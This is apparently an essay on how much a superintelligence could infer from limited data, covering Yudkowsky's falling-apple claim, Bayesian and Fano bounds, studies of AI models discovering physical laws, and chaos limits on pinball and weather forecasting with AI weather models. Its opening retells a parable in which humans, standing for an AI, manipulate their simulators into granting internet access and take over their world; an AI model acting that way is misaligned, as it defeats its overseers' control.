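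Physicists spend ten years studying this grid. Their best theory is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. To check this, they give bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' own models predict the other 224. A second grid then arrives, in which the objects have moved slightly. The third shows how the motion accelerates, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted.

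The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens who are running Earth as a simulation. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and take over their world. This takes three days in the aliens' time and half a billion years in the humans' time. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. Riemann had invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, so a mind that had explored enough mathematics could have had general relativity ready in advance. Yudkowsky claims only that, after three frames of the falling apple, the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one compared with Newton's mechanics. He adds that a superintelligence might guess it from the first frame if that frame showed a bent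 blade of grass.

The story gives limited support to the claim about the apple. Its physicists start with a whole civilisation's science and mathematics and later read the aliens' physics papers, so their victory depends partly on the aliens' experiments.

### What three positions determine

Suppose the centre of the apple is 100, 120 and 151 pixels below the top of the image in the three frames. It moves 20 pixels and then 31, so its speed rises by 11 pixels per frame. This second difference,

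$$a = y_3 - 2y_2 + y_1 = 11,$$

is an acceleration in pixels per frame squared. It is all that the three positions reveal about the law of motion, because the other two numbers one can extract from them are just the apple's starting position and speed. The frames can't even test whether the acceleration is constant, since some curve of constant acceleration passes through any three points. The fourth frame is the first that could contradict it.

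Converting the acceleration to ordinary units requires the size of a pixel, $s$, and the frame rate, $f$:

$$g = a\,s\,f^2.$$

If a pixel covers a millimetre and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the apple accelerates at 9.9 metres per second squared, close to the value on Earth. At 12 frames a second, the same three frames would give 1.6, about the value on the Moon. A mind that has only the frames can't tell the two cases apart, though anyone could who also knows how large apples are and how fast webcams run.

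Einstein's theory and Newton's make slightly different predictions for the apple. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic corrections are of order

$$\frac{GM}{Rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Earth's mass and radius and $c$ is the speed of light. That is 7 parts in 10 billion. An image 1,000 pixels high locates the apple to about one part in a thousand, and the correction to an acceleration of 11 pixels is about 8 billionths of a pixel. Averaging wouldn't close this gap in practice. Reducing a random error of one part in a thousand to the size of the correction takes about two trillion independent measurements, or more than 2,000 years of video. Even then, the observer doesn't know in advance how strong gravity should be, so a constant correction would simply look like slightly stronger gravity.

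Bayes' rule shows what this does to the two theories. Write $E$ for Einstein's, $N$ for Newton's and $D$ for the frames:

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid N)}.$$

The last factor equals 1 to within about one part in 100 million, so any preference for general relativity over Newton's theory has to come from the prior probabilities. If general relativity starts out a thousandth as probable as Newton's theory, it is still a thousandth as probable after three frames.

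Yudkowsky's claim holds despite this calculation, but the apple has little to do with it. A Solomonoff reasoner gives some weight to every computable law before it sees any data. It would still be considering general relativity at the third frame because nothing had ruled it out.

### Many laws fit the same frames

titotal reads the passage as a claim about deduction. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list of likely laws, and one frame of an apple plus one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. titotal allows that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would invent the equations, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could write them down too.

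titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between frames, the pattern on its skin shifts more near the middle than at the edges, and this suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame suggests that objects can accelerate. But the returns diminish quickly, since the 21st frame of a steadily accelerating apple adds very little to the first 20.

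The apple's acceleration also doesn't establish that masses attract each other. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally speed up. The spaceship is a serious rival, because a founding principle of general relativity is that no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from the room's acceleration. A preference for simple explanations counts against Newton's, which requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture.

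Two apples falling side by side would make Newton's theory of gravity look less plausible, because they don't visibly approach each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the attraction is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, enough to move each of them a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, apparently from not dividing the force by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

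The frames also don't show how gravity changes with distance. As the apple falls one metre, gravity would strengthen by 3 parts in 10 million under an inverse-square law and by 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law, and both changes are too small to see on a webcam.

Some readers defended the original claim. They said any sensible reasoner would expect the world to extend beyond the edges of the picture, so a large body off-screen isn't so strange. They also argued that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence spreading from a point thins out over the surface of a growing sphere. titotal agreed that this makes the law worth considering, but asked what evidence there was that gravity varies with distance at all. That seems the right question, because the defenders' argument is about which laws deserve a high weight before any evidence.

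### How simple is general relativity?

The frames don't change the odds between Newton and Einstein, so the remaining dispute is about the prior. Defenders of the claim note that Einstein's equations are short, given the mathematics of curved spaces. They think Newton's theory seems much simpler to us partly because we take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to specify it. They add that a simplicity prior depends on how long a law takes to state, so it doesn't matter that Einstein's equations are very hard to solve.

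titotal replied that Newton's law still takes fewer symbols, and that a constant downward pull takes fewer again while predicting the same frames. This last point is a problem for both famous theories, because it means that a simpler rival fits the data just as well. titotal did concede that general relativity is a natural idea for someone who already knows the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. Einstein knew both, but three frames of an apple supply neither.

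How much weight general relativity starts with depends partly on the choice of universal machine. If the machine's language has curved geometry built in, general relativity has a short program and gets a large weight. If its program is 50 bits longer than that of Newton's theory, it starts with about a quadrillionth of the Newtonian theory's weight, and any realistic reasoner could hardly be said to be considering it directly.

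A better argument that a superintelligence could infer physics from the frames uses the apple's existence instead of its fall. Apples depend on chemistry, and Newtonian physics can't explain why atoms are stable. A sufficiently powerful mind might work out which simple laws allow a world with fruit and cameras in it, and reach modern physics that way. But it would have to know that the picture shows a real apple. A post by titotal invites readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. One reader replied that somebody must have made the pictures, so the laws of the universe must allow such a person to exist. That is true, but it's unclear how far it narrows down the laws.

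### Evidence counted in bits

Yudkowsky agrees that finite data can support only so much inference, and he correctly says that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with total probability $p$ predict that the next bit is a 1 and the rest predict a 0. A 1 arrives with probability $p$ and eliminates $1-p$, while a 0 arrives with probability $1-p$ and eliminates $p$. The expected amount eliminated is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which has a maximum of one half at $p = 1/2$.

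$n$ bits can single out one hypothesis from at most $2^n$ equally likely ones. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 hypotheses, and twenty can distinguish about a million. With a million hypotheses and ten bits of data, even a perfect reasoner would pick the right one at most about once in a thousand tries.

By this count, the apple video seems to hold far more bits than are needed to specify general relativity. Three uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels hold 22 million bits, and one defender guessed that the theory would fit into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a small amount of data can only support modest conclusions. Yudkowsky compares that mistake to facing a supernova in a flame-retardant suit because the supernova's power output is bounded.

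However, the size of a file is only an upper limit on how much can be learned from it, and most of its bits may be irrelevant to the question. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera is no use in a dark room with the lens cap on. Measuring the apple's position to one part in a thousand yields about ten bits. The three frames together provide less than $10^{-16}$ bits, on average, for deciding between Newton's and Einstein's theories.

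*Fano's inequality* turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Let $X$ be the true law, one of $M$ possibilities, let $Y$ be the data, and let $P_e$ be the probability that the reasoner's best guess is wrong. Then

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(M-1),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the law that remains after seeing the data, and $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. The right-hand side is the cost of correcting the guess. Someone who knows the answer first tells the reasoner whether the guess was right, which takes $h(P_e)$ bits on average. If it was wrong, she also has to say which of the other $M-1$ laws is true. This correction can't take fewer bits than the uncertainty it removes.

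If eight laws are equally likely, the reasoner starts with three bits of uncertainty. If the data supply one bit, two remain, and by Fano's inequality any reasoner will be wrong at least 37% of the time. Two bits of data lower the minimum to 14%. If all eight laws predict the same data, the data supply no information and the minimum is 7/8, the error rate of a blind guess. No computation on the data can add information (the data-processing inequality), so these minimums apply even to a superintelligence.

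Thinking can still change which theory a reasoner prefers, for example by exposing a contradiction in one or finding a shorter way to state another. But if two consistent theories predict exactly the same observations, thinking cannot produce evidence for one over the other.

### Background knowledge, better instruments and chosen experiments

Prior knowledge makes the apple problem much easier. An observer who knows the size of an apple and the frame rate of a webcam can measure the Earth's gravity from 11 pixels. A current AI system would do better still, because its training data covers general relativity and it could recognise the situation without deriving anything.

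titotal makes an exception for a video that happens to include astronomical data. The main early evidence for general relativity was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 40 arcseconds a century beyond what Newton's theory predicts, and a tiny bending of starlight near the sun, observed during an eclipse. Some of titotal's readers suggested that the light on the apple might be more informative than its fall, because coloured fringes from the lens could reveal something about the nature of light. titotal answered that a webcam records only three broad colour channels, not a spectrum. Two very good clocks would be more useful than any webcam. General relativity predicts that a clock one metre above another runs faster by about one part in $10^{16}$, which the best atomic clocks can detect.

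The largest improvement comes from choosing the next observation. If a million candidate laws are equally likely, experiments that each rule out half of the remaining laws will find the right one in about 20 steps, while testing one law at a time will take about half a million on average.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an example from a simulated world with altered physics. When a red ball hit a blue ball, the red one turned blue and the blue one turned red, and a second collision restored the original colours. Colliding balls might swap colours, or each ball might flip to the other colour regardless of what colour it hits. Both laws predict the same result for every red-blue collision, so watching a thousand more would not help tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra, the AI model exploring this world, collided two red balls instead.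 Swapping predicts that both stay red, and flipping predicts that both turn blue. Both stayed red, so a single bit of evidence was enough to rule out flipping.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The apple video lacks the evidence for Newton's law, but AI systems can also fail to find a law when they have ample evidence for it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect score).

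To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on planets, then ran a program that searches for a formula matching its force predictions. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the same search used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, velocities and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

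An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because that mass cancels out of the equation of motion, so nobody could calculate the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the extra training. The network still failed, even though it only had to learn how the force changes with distance.

They also ran a small test on three then-current language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models, but they evidently didn't recognise it in the unlabelled numbers.

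*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the first failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

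Given 100 past positions, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century. Given only two, it learned to calculate forces as Newton did, and Liu and colleagues could recover the force from its internal activity almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the next position is twice the current one minus the previous one, plus a term for the acceleration. That term is the same second difference used in the apple video.

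Liu and colleagues describe looking only at the recent past as a minimal assumption. It seems to me a substantial hint, because someone would choose exactly two positions only if they already knew that the law fixes accelerations. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's method, even though that is the method that extends to falling apples.

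### AI systems that investigate invented worlds

More recent tests let language models experiment in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, so they can't just recall the answer. An agent can usually get the evidence it needs by making the right observations, so a low score mostly reflects the agent's shortcomings rather than a limit on inference.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds for *DiscoverPhysics*. Some contained invisible particles, and in others the forces changed over time. The agent released test particles, observed their paths, and then submitted a program to predict new paths and a written explanation. It passed if the program was accurate and the explanation nearly complete. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts.

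GPT-5.5 predicted the paths more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds, apparently because it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. Like the orbit experiments, *DiscoverPhysics* shows that a model can predict well without explaining well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also finds, on 118 problems drawn from published science, that a good fit to data doesn't guarantee a scientifically valid law.

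Wiemann and colleagues also measured the value of choosing experiments by replacing the agent's choices with random ones. The two strongest models did better when they chose for themselves, but the open-source models did about as well with random experiments, so being able to choose helps only an agent that can pick good experiments.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a model choose its own experiments can even lower its success rate. Models had to find the exact formula behind some data, using either four preset observations or experiments they chose themselves. On altered versions of recently published laws, choosing the experiments raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 9.7% to 16.7%, but lowered that of the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra from 8.3% to 1.4%.

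Knowledge of familiar laws also hindered the models. With four preset observations, they found the correct formula for 59% of classic laws on average, but for none of the altered versions. Four observations may be too few for anyone to identify some of the altered formulas, so part of this failure could be an information limit. That limit can't explain all of the failure, because the top score on the altered classics was only 1.7% even when the models chose their own experiments and decided when to stop.

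The worlds in the study by Yang and colleagues are harder in another way, because nobody tells the agent that there is a law to find. It simply receives a room full of objects and an invitation to explore. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, while the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also described the law correctly in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. (Another language model did the grading.)

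Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might differ and giving it a clue about where to look raised its success rate to 28.6%. Taking away its ability to build measuring devices cut the rate to 4.8%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved.

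## Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

The reasoner watching the apple had too little evidence to find the law, but weather forecasters already know the laws they need. Physicists worked out the equations for moving air in the nineteenth century, and forecasters now have satellites, balloons and supercomputers as well. Yet Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks, however good the equipment. The cause is chaos, though AI weather models have recently reopened the question of how firm the limit is.

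### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how errors grow on a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. The ball moves at constant speed without friction and bounces perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible, so she needs to know where it will go.

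Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $\delta$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways. The difference is an angle of at least $\delta/R$, and reflection doubles it. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, their paths are therefore at least

$$\frac{2L}{R}\,\delta = 5\,\delta$$

apart. The next bounce multiplies the new distance by 5 again, so after $N$ bounces the error is at least $5^N\delta$. An error as wide as an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely. The game involves no chance, and anyone could trace the path with a ruler and compass if she knew exactly where it started.

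If a prediction is usable until its error reaches $\Delta$, the number of predictable bounces is

$$N = \frac{\log(\Delta/\delta)}{\log 5}.$$

Heninger and Johnson say that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement adds 1.4 bounces.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
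|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| $10^{-10}$ metres (an atom) | 12 |
| $10^{-17}$ metres | 22 |

The last row corrects Heninger's claim that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The limit is much smaller for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it is about $10^{-17}$ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. In practice, the atomic roughness of the disks would spoil the prediction well before that limit mattered. Heninger's conclusion barely changes, because the ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only ten bounces.

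We can also count this in bits. Locating the ball to within an atom's width on a scale of 2 cm takes about 28 bits. Each bounce uses up $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, so after 12 bounces the measurement no longer helps predict where the ball is. Even a superintelligence would need a more precise measurement to predict further ahead. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong accept the calculation but object that a limit on predicting the ball isn't a limit on controlling it.

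The same formula applies to any system whose errors grow at a steady exponential rate. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, estimate that the fastest-growing errors in weather forecasts double roughly every 1.5 to 2 days. If all errors grew at that rate, each halving of the errors in today's measurements would extend forecasts by another 1.5 to 2 days, and enough halvings would extend them to any date. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a stronger argument, which implies that the gain from each halving shrinks towards zero.

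### Lorenz's two arguments

Lorenz discovered chaos by accident in a computer simulation of the weather. He restarted a run using numbers from a printout, which rounded .506127 to .506, and the new run ended up dramatically different from the old one (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*). In 1963 he published a chaotic model with three equations. Its errors grow much as they do in pinball, so a forecaster could predict as far ahead as she liked if she made the starting error small enough. Lorenz couldn't tell what this implied for the real atmosphere, and wrote that the limit might be a few days or a few centuries. Lorenz (1975) later explained that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate.

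His 1969 argument is different, although many people confuse the two. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that Lorenz had the later argument in mind in 1972, when he asked in a talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the storm system double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. A forecaster who measures in finer detail is therefore left with errors that grow faster. Lorenz proposed that the time until the forecast fails "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

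A short calculation shows how this can happen. In turbulent air, the speed of an eddy grows roughly as the cube root of its size $\ell$. The time an eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so it grows as $\ell^{2/3}$. Suppose that an error in eddies of one size takes about this long to spoil the prediction of eddies twice as large. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes a time $T$, the step before it takes $2^{-2/3}$ or 63% as long, the one before that 63% as long again, and so on. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest systems after

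$$T\left(1 + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-4/3} + \dots\right) = \frac{T}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,T.$$

Infinitely many steps take a finite time. Palmer uses a simpler series in which each step takes half as long as the next one up, so the steps add up to $2T$, where $T$ is the length of the longest step. If a model can forecast usefully seven days ahead, halving the size of the smallest features it represents extends that to 10.5 days. Halving again extends it to 12.25 days, and no number of halvings extends it beyond 14.

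In the $\ell^{2/3}$ version, the gains fade quickly. If the largest systems are 5,000 km across and $T$ is five days, the limit is 13.5 days. A forecaster who knows everything about features larger than about 5 km falls only three hours short of that limit. If she knows everything down to features of 5 metres, she falls two minutes short. In pinball, the same thousandfold improvement always adds about four bounces.

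The exponent 2/3 rests on an assumption about how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes, and that assumption is only partly true. If the energy falls with wavenumber $k$ (which is higher for smaller motions) as $k^{-p}$, the turnover time grows as $\ell^{(3-p)/2}$. A $p$ of 5/3 gives the 2/3 above. But if $p$ is 3, every step takes equally long, the sum is infinite, and there is no fixed limit, as in ordinary chaos. According to Garg and colleagues, aircraft measurements show $p$ close to 5/3 for motions smaller than 500 to 1,000 km and close to 3 for larger ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes this as the main objection to the 1969 model, in which Lorenz emphasised results that used 5/3 even for large weather systems. The objection affects the length of the limit more than its existence, because only a few doublings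 separate 500 km from the largest systems on Earth. Those steps add a finite amount to a sum that still converges at the small end.

The limit may not be absolute either. At scales of around a millimetre, air is viscous enough to smooth out eddies, and ordinary chaos should return. A forecaster who knew the wind everywhere to within a millimetre could keep extending her forecast by measuring more precisely, but each halving of her error would add only a fraction of a second.

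Palmer calls this a singular limit, meaning that an error of exactly zero behaves differently from even the smallest error above zero. He borrows an example from the physicist Michael Berry. If you bite into an apple and find part of a maggot, the smaller the part, the more of the maggot you have eaten, but if you find no maggot, you may not have eaten any. Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the equations of fluid flow have this property. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, which asks whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

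### Where the two weeks came from

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere, errors had doubled every five days, and extrapolation gave a limit of about two weeks. Two weeks is 2.8 doublings, so if the growth was steady, the starting errors must have been about a seventh of the size at which a forecast becomes worthless. That may have been reasonable for the 1960s. But on this reasoning, halving the starting errors would have added five days, so the original two weeks was a limit for observations of a certain quality, not the kind of limit Lorenz argued for in 1969.

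Later estimates from much better models are still close to two weeks. According to Vonich and Hakim, a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the errors in current starting states tenfold would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Judt ran pairs of nearly identical simulations in a model fine enough to represent storm clouds. The differences stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Experiments with physics-based models also support Lorenz's mechanism. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe how tiny errors in these models grow quickly where moist air rises and condenses, then spread to larger scales until they affect planet-sized patterns after about two weeks.

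All of these studies measure how fast two copies of a model drift apart, so they measure the limit for the model's atmosphere and only indirectly the limit for the real one. They also don't show that the smallest scales limit today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined the starting errors in forecasts of two winter storms and found that they were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that forecasts of features tens to hundreds of kilometres across may often fail because of errors in the large-scale pattern, which better observations could reduce. If current forecasts are useful for about ten days and the limit is 15 to 17, useful forecasts could extend five to seven days further, and much of that gain depends on better instruments.

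### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would have led a model to correctly predict the weather that followed. They used GraphCast, a neural network built by Google DeepMind that takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Feeding its predictions back in produces a forecast of any length. For the real weather, they used ERA5, a record that the European weather centre reconstructs by combining past observations with a physics-based model.

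The search began with the ERA5 starting state and a two-day forecast. Vonich and Hakim compared the forecast with the weather that followed and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error. Developers use the same calculus to train neural networks, but here the network stayed fixed and its input changed. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeated this up to 100 times. Then they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued. They optimised 732 starting states this way, for midnight and noon on every day of 2020, each over 14 days. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and went up to 32 days.

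The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the error fell by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim measured how long the 61 longer forecasts stayed useful with the *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted departures from normal conditions with the actual ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually consider 0.6 the minimum for practical use. One standard test variable is the height of the pressure level that has about half the atmosphere's mass below it. For this variable, the score stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

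But these were not forecasts, because the search used the weather of the following weeks to find the starting state. Suppose someone films 12 bounces of a pinball and then looks for a launch that reproduces them in a simulation. She may well find one, because a tiny change to the launch can move the twelfth bounce anywhere, which is also what made the ball unpredictable. At the moment of launch, she couldn't have told that launch from the millions of others that fitted her measurements equally well. Each optimised starting state likewise contains information about the future that nobody had on the day. Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof and say that finding such states in real time remains an open problem.

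Their argument for a longer limit doesn't require a usable forecast, though. They argue that if small-scale disturbances redirected the large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should lead a model along the real path for a month. They also doubt that the search just exploited quirks of the network, because it had to match 56 successive states even in the 14-day version, and the error always settled at a clear minimum that ten times as many rounds hardly lowered.

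A change to the starting state can also compensate for errors in GraphCast, which is the experiment's weak point. For example, if the model moves storms too slowly, the search can start them further along. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the optimised states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network built by Huawei. Pangu-Weather benefited most on day four, when its average error was 21% lower, compared with 62% lower for GraphCast. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The comparison put Pangu-Weather at a slight disadvantage, because it can use only one of the two optimised moments and doesn't take the vertical wind as an input.

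Some of the corrections probably fixed real errors in ERA5. On average, the corrections strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date.

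### Was the starting state wrong, or the model?

Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of correction in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They first kept the starting state fixed and made a separate small correction to GraphCast's weights for each of 36 start dates in 2017. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers cut the error at ten days by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state had. Adjusting both at once was hardly better than adjusting either alone, and how they divided the correction between the two made little difference. A good match with the real weather therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

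The researchers then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could change the starting state only if this improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, the search adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. With this check, the corrected starting states reduced GraphCast's ten-day errors by 31%, compared with 79% without it. The improvement in Pangu-Weather's forecasts rose from 14% to 21%. The much smaller gap between the models suggests that most of what the original method had found was specific to GraphCast.

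Even the remaining improvement may not come from a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. Both networks learned from ERA5, so using one to check the other would not reveal an error they share. The changes to GraphCast's weights are also hard to interpret as improvements to the model, because without the matching starting states they made its day-five forecasts 9% worse.

When Vonich and Hakim allowed a different correction to the weights for each day of the forecast, the match improved further, with 87% less error over the full ten days. They admit that they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, and that this makes them less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

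### AI weather models without butterflies

AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. They learned from about 40 years of weather data, although an earlier estimate had put the amount needed for forecasting from data alone at $10^{30}$ years. That estimate was for a method that finds a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn general rules for how the weather changes.

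However, these AI models seem to lack the butterfly effect. Palmer describes an experiment in which Selz and Craig ran pairs of forecasts from almost identical starting states, then repeated it with the difference a thousand times smaller. The smaller difference grew much faster in a physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's 1969 argument, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that differences in AI models grow at the same rate however small they are. The models are still chaotic, but in the same way as Lorenz's three equations.

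Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and many AI models learn from snapshots 6 or 24 hours apart. To test this explanation, they used a simplified mathematical atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 identically designed networks on different versions of its data. The networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at short intervals developed something like it, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

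The released versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. Its developers trained separate networks to predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one repeatedly to produce longer forecasts. The anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network, but for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Small differences in the starting state grew slowly in the 24-hour network and quickly in the 1-hour network.

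The gap may also come from the number of steps. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the 1-hour network, and each step can introduce new errors. The simplified atmosphere is better evidence, because networks given only its slow variables mostly still behaved like ordinary AI weather models, even with the shortest steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that Pangu-Weather's 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect, and they note that it produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

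Fuller data lead to worse forecasts here because of how these networks learn. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of clouds and gusts on the large-scale weather without having to track each one. A network that does track them also inherits their rapidly growing errors. An ideal predictor could ignore whatever data didn't help, so the result doesn't lower the limit for the best possible forecaster.

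They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One predicted the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward-running counterpart. This should be practically impossible with the physical equations. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time goes forward, so a simulation that runs backwards amplifies them until it breaks down. The coarse data contain so little of this small-scale mixing that the networks can treat the weather as almost reversible.

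### What remains in dispute

Vonich and Hakim knew that GraphCast lacks rapid error growth at small scales, and they suggest that this may be an advantage. They think small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, so a model may lose little by leaving them out. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) offers some theoretical support. It finds that, in idealised two-dimensional flow, interactions among many motions can make the large-scale pattern more predictable, contrary to the picture that Lorenz popularised. But air moves in three dimensions, and a two-dimensional description is least accurate at the small scales that matter most in Lorenz's argument.

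Palmer, by contrast, says AI models don't contain the physics of the real butterfly effect. Observations are too widely spaced to capture the small scales, so the models' training data don't include the growth of errors there. If he is right, experiments with GraphCast can't show whether a butterfly effect limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

The results of Hassanzadeh and colleagues fit Palmer's view better. In their simplified atmosphere, where they know the exact equations, the fast variables control how quickly errors grow in the slow ones, and networks trained without the fast variables underestimate that growth by a factor of about eight. This doesn't settle the matter, because the real atmosphere may behave differently. The main evidence that it behaves the same way comes from physics-based models, which have known faults, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreeing with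 such a model doesn't necessarily make an AI model wrong.

Vonich and Hakim suggest testing their optimised starting states in physics-based models next. If the forecasts still followed the real weather for three or four weeks, that would cast serious doubt on the two-week limit. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the states might just be tuned to GraphCast. Finding good starting states using only the observations available when the forecast is made would be much stronger evidence against the limit, but nobody has done this yet.

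### Averages can outlast particular states

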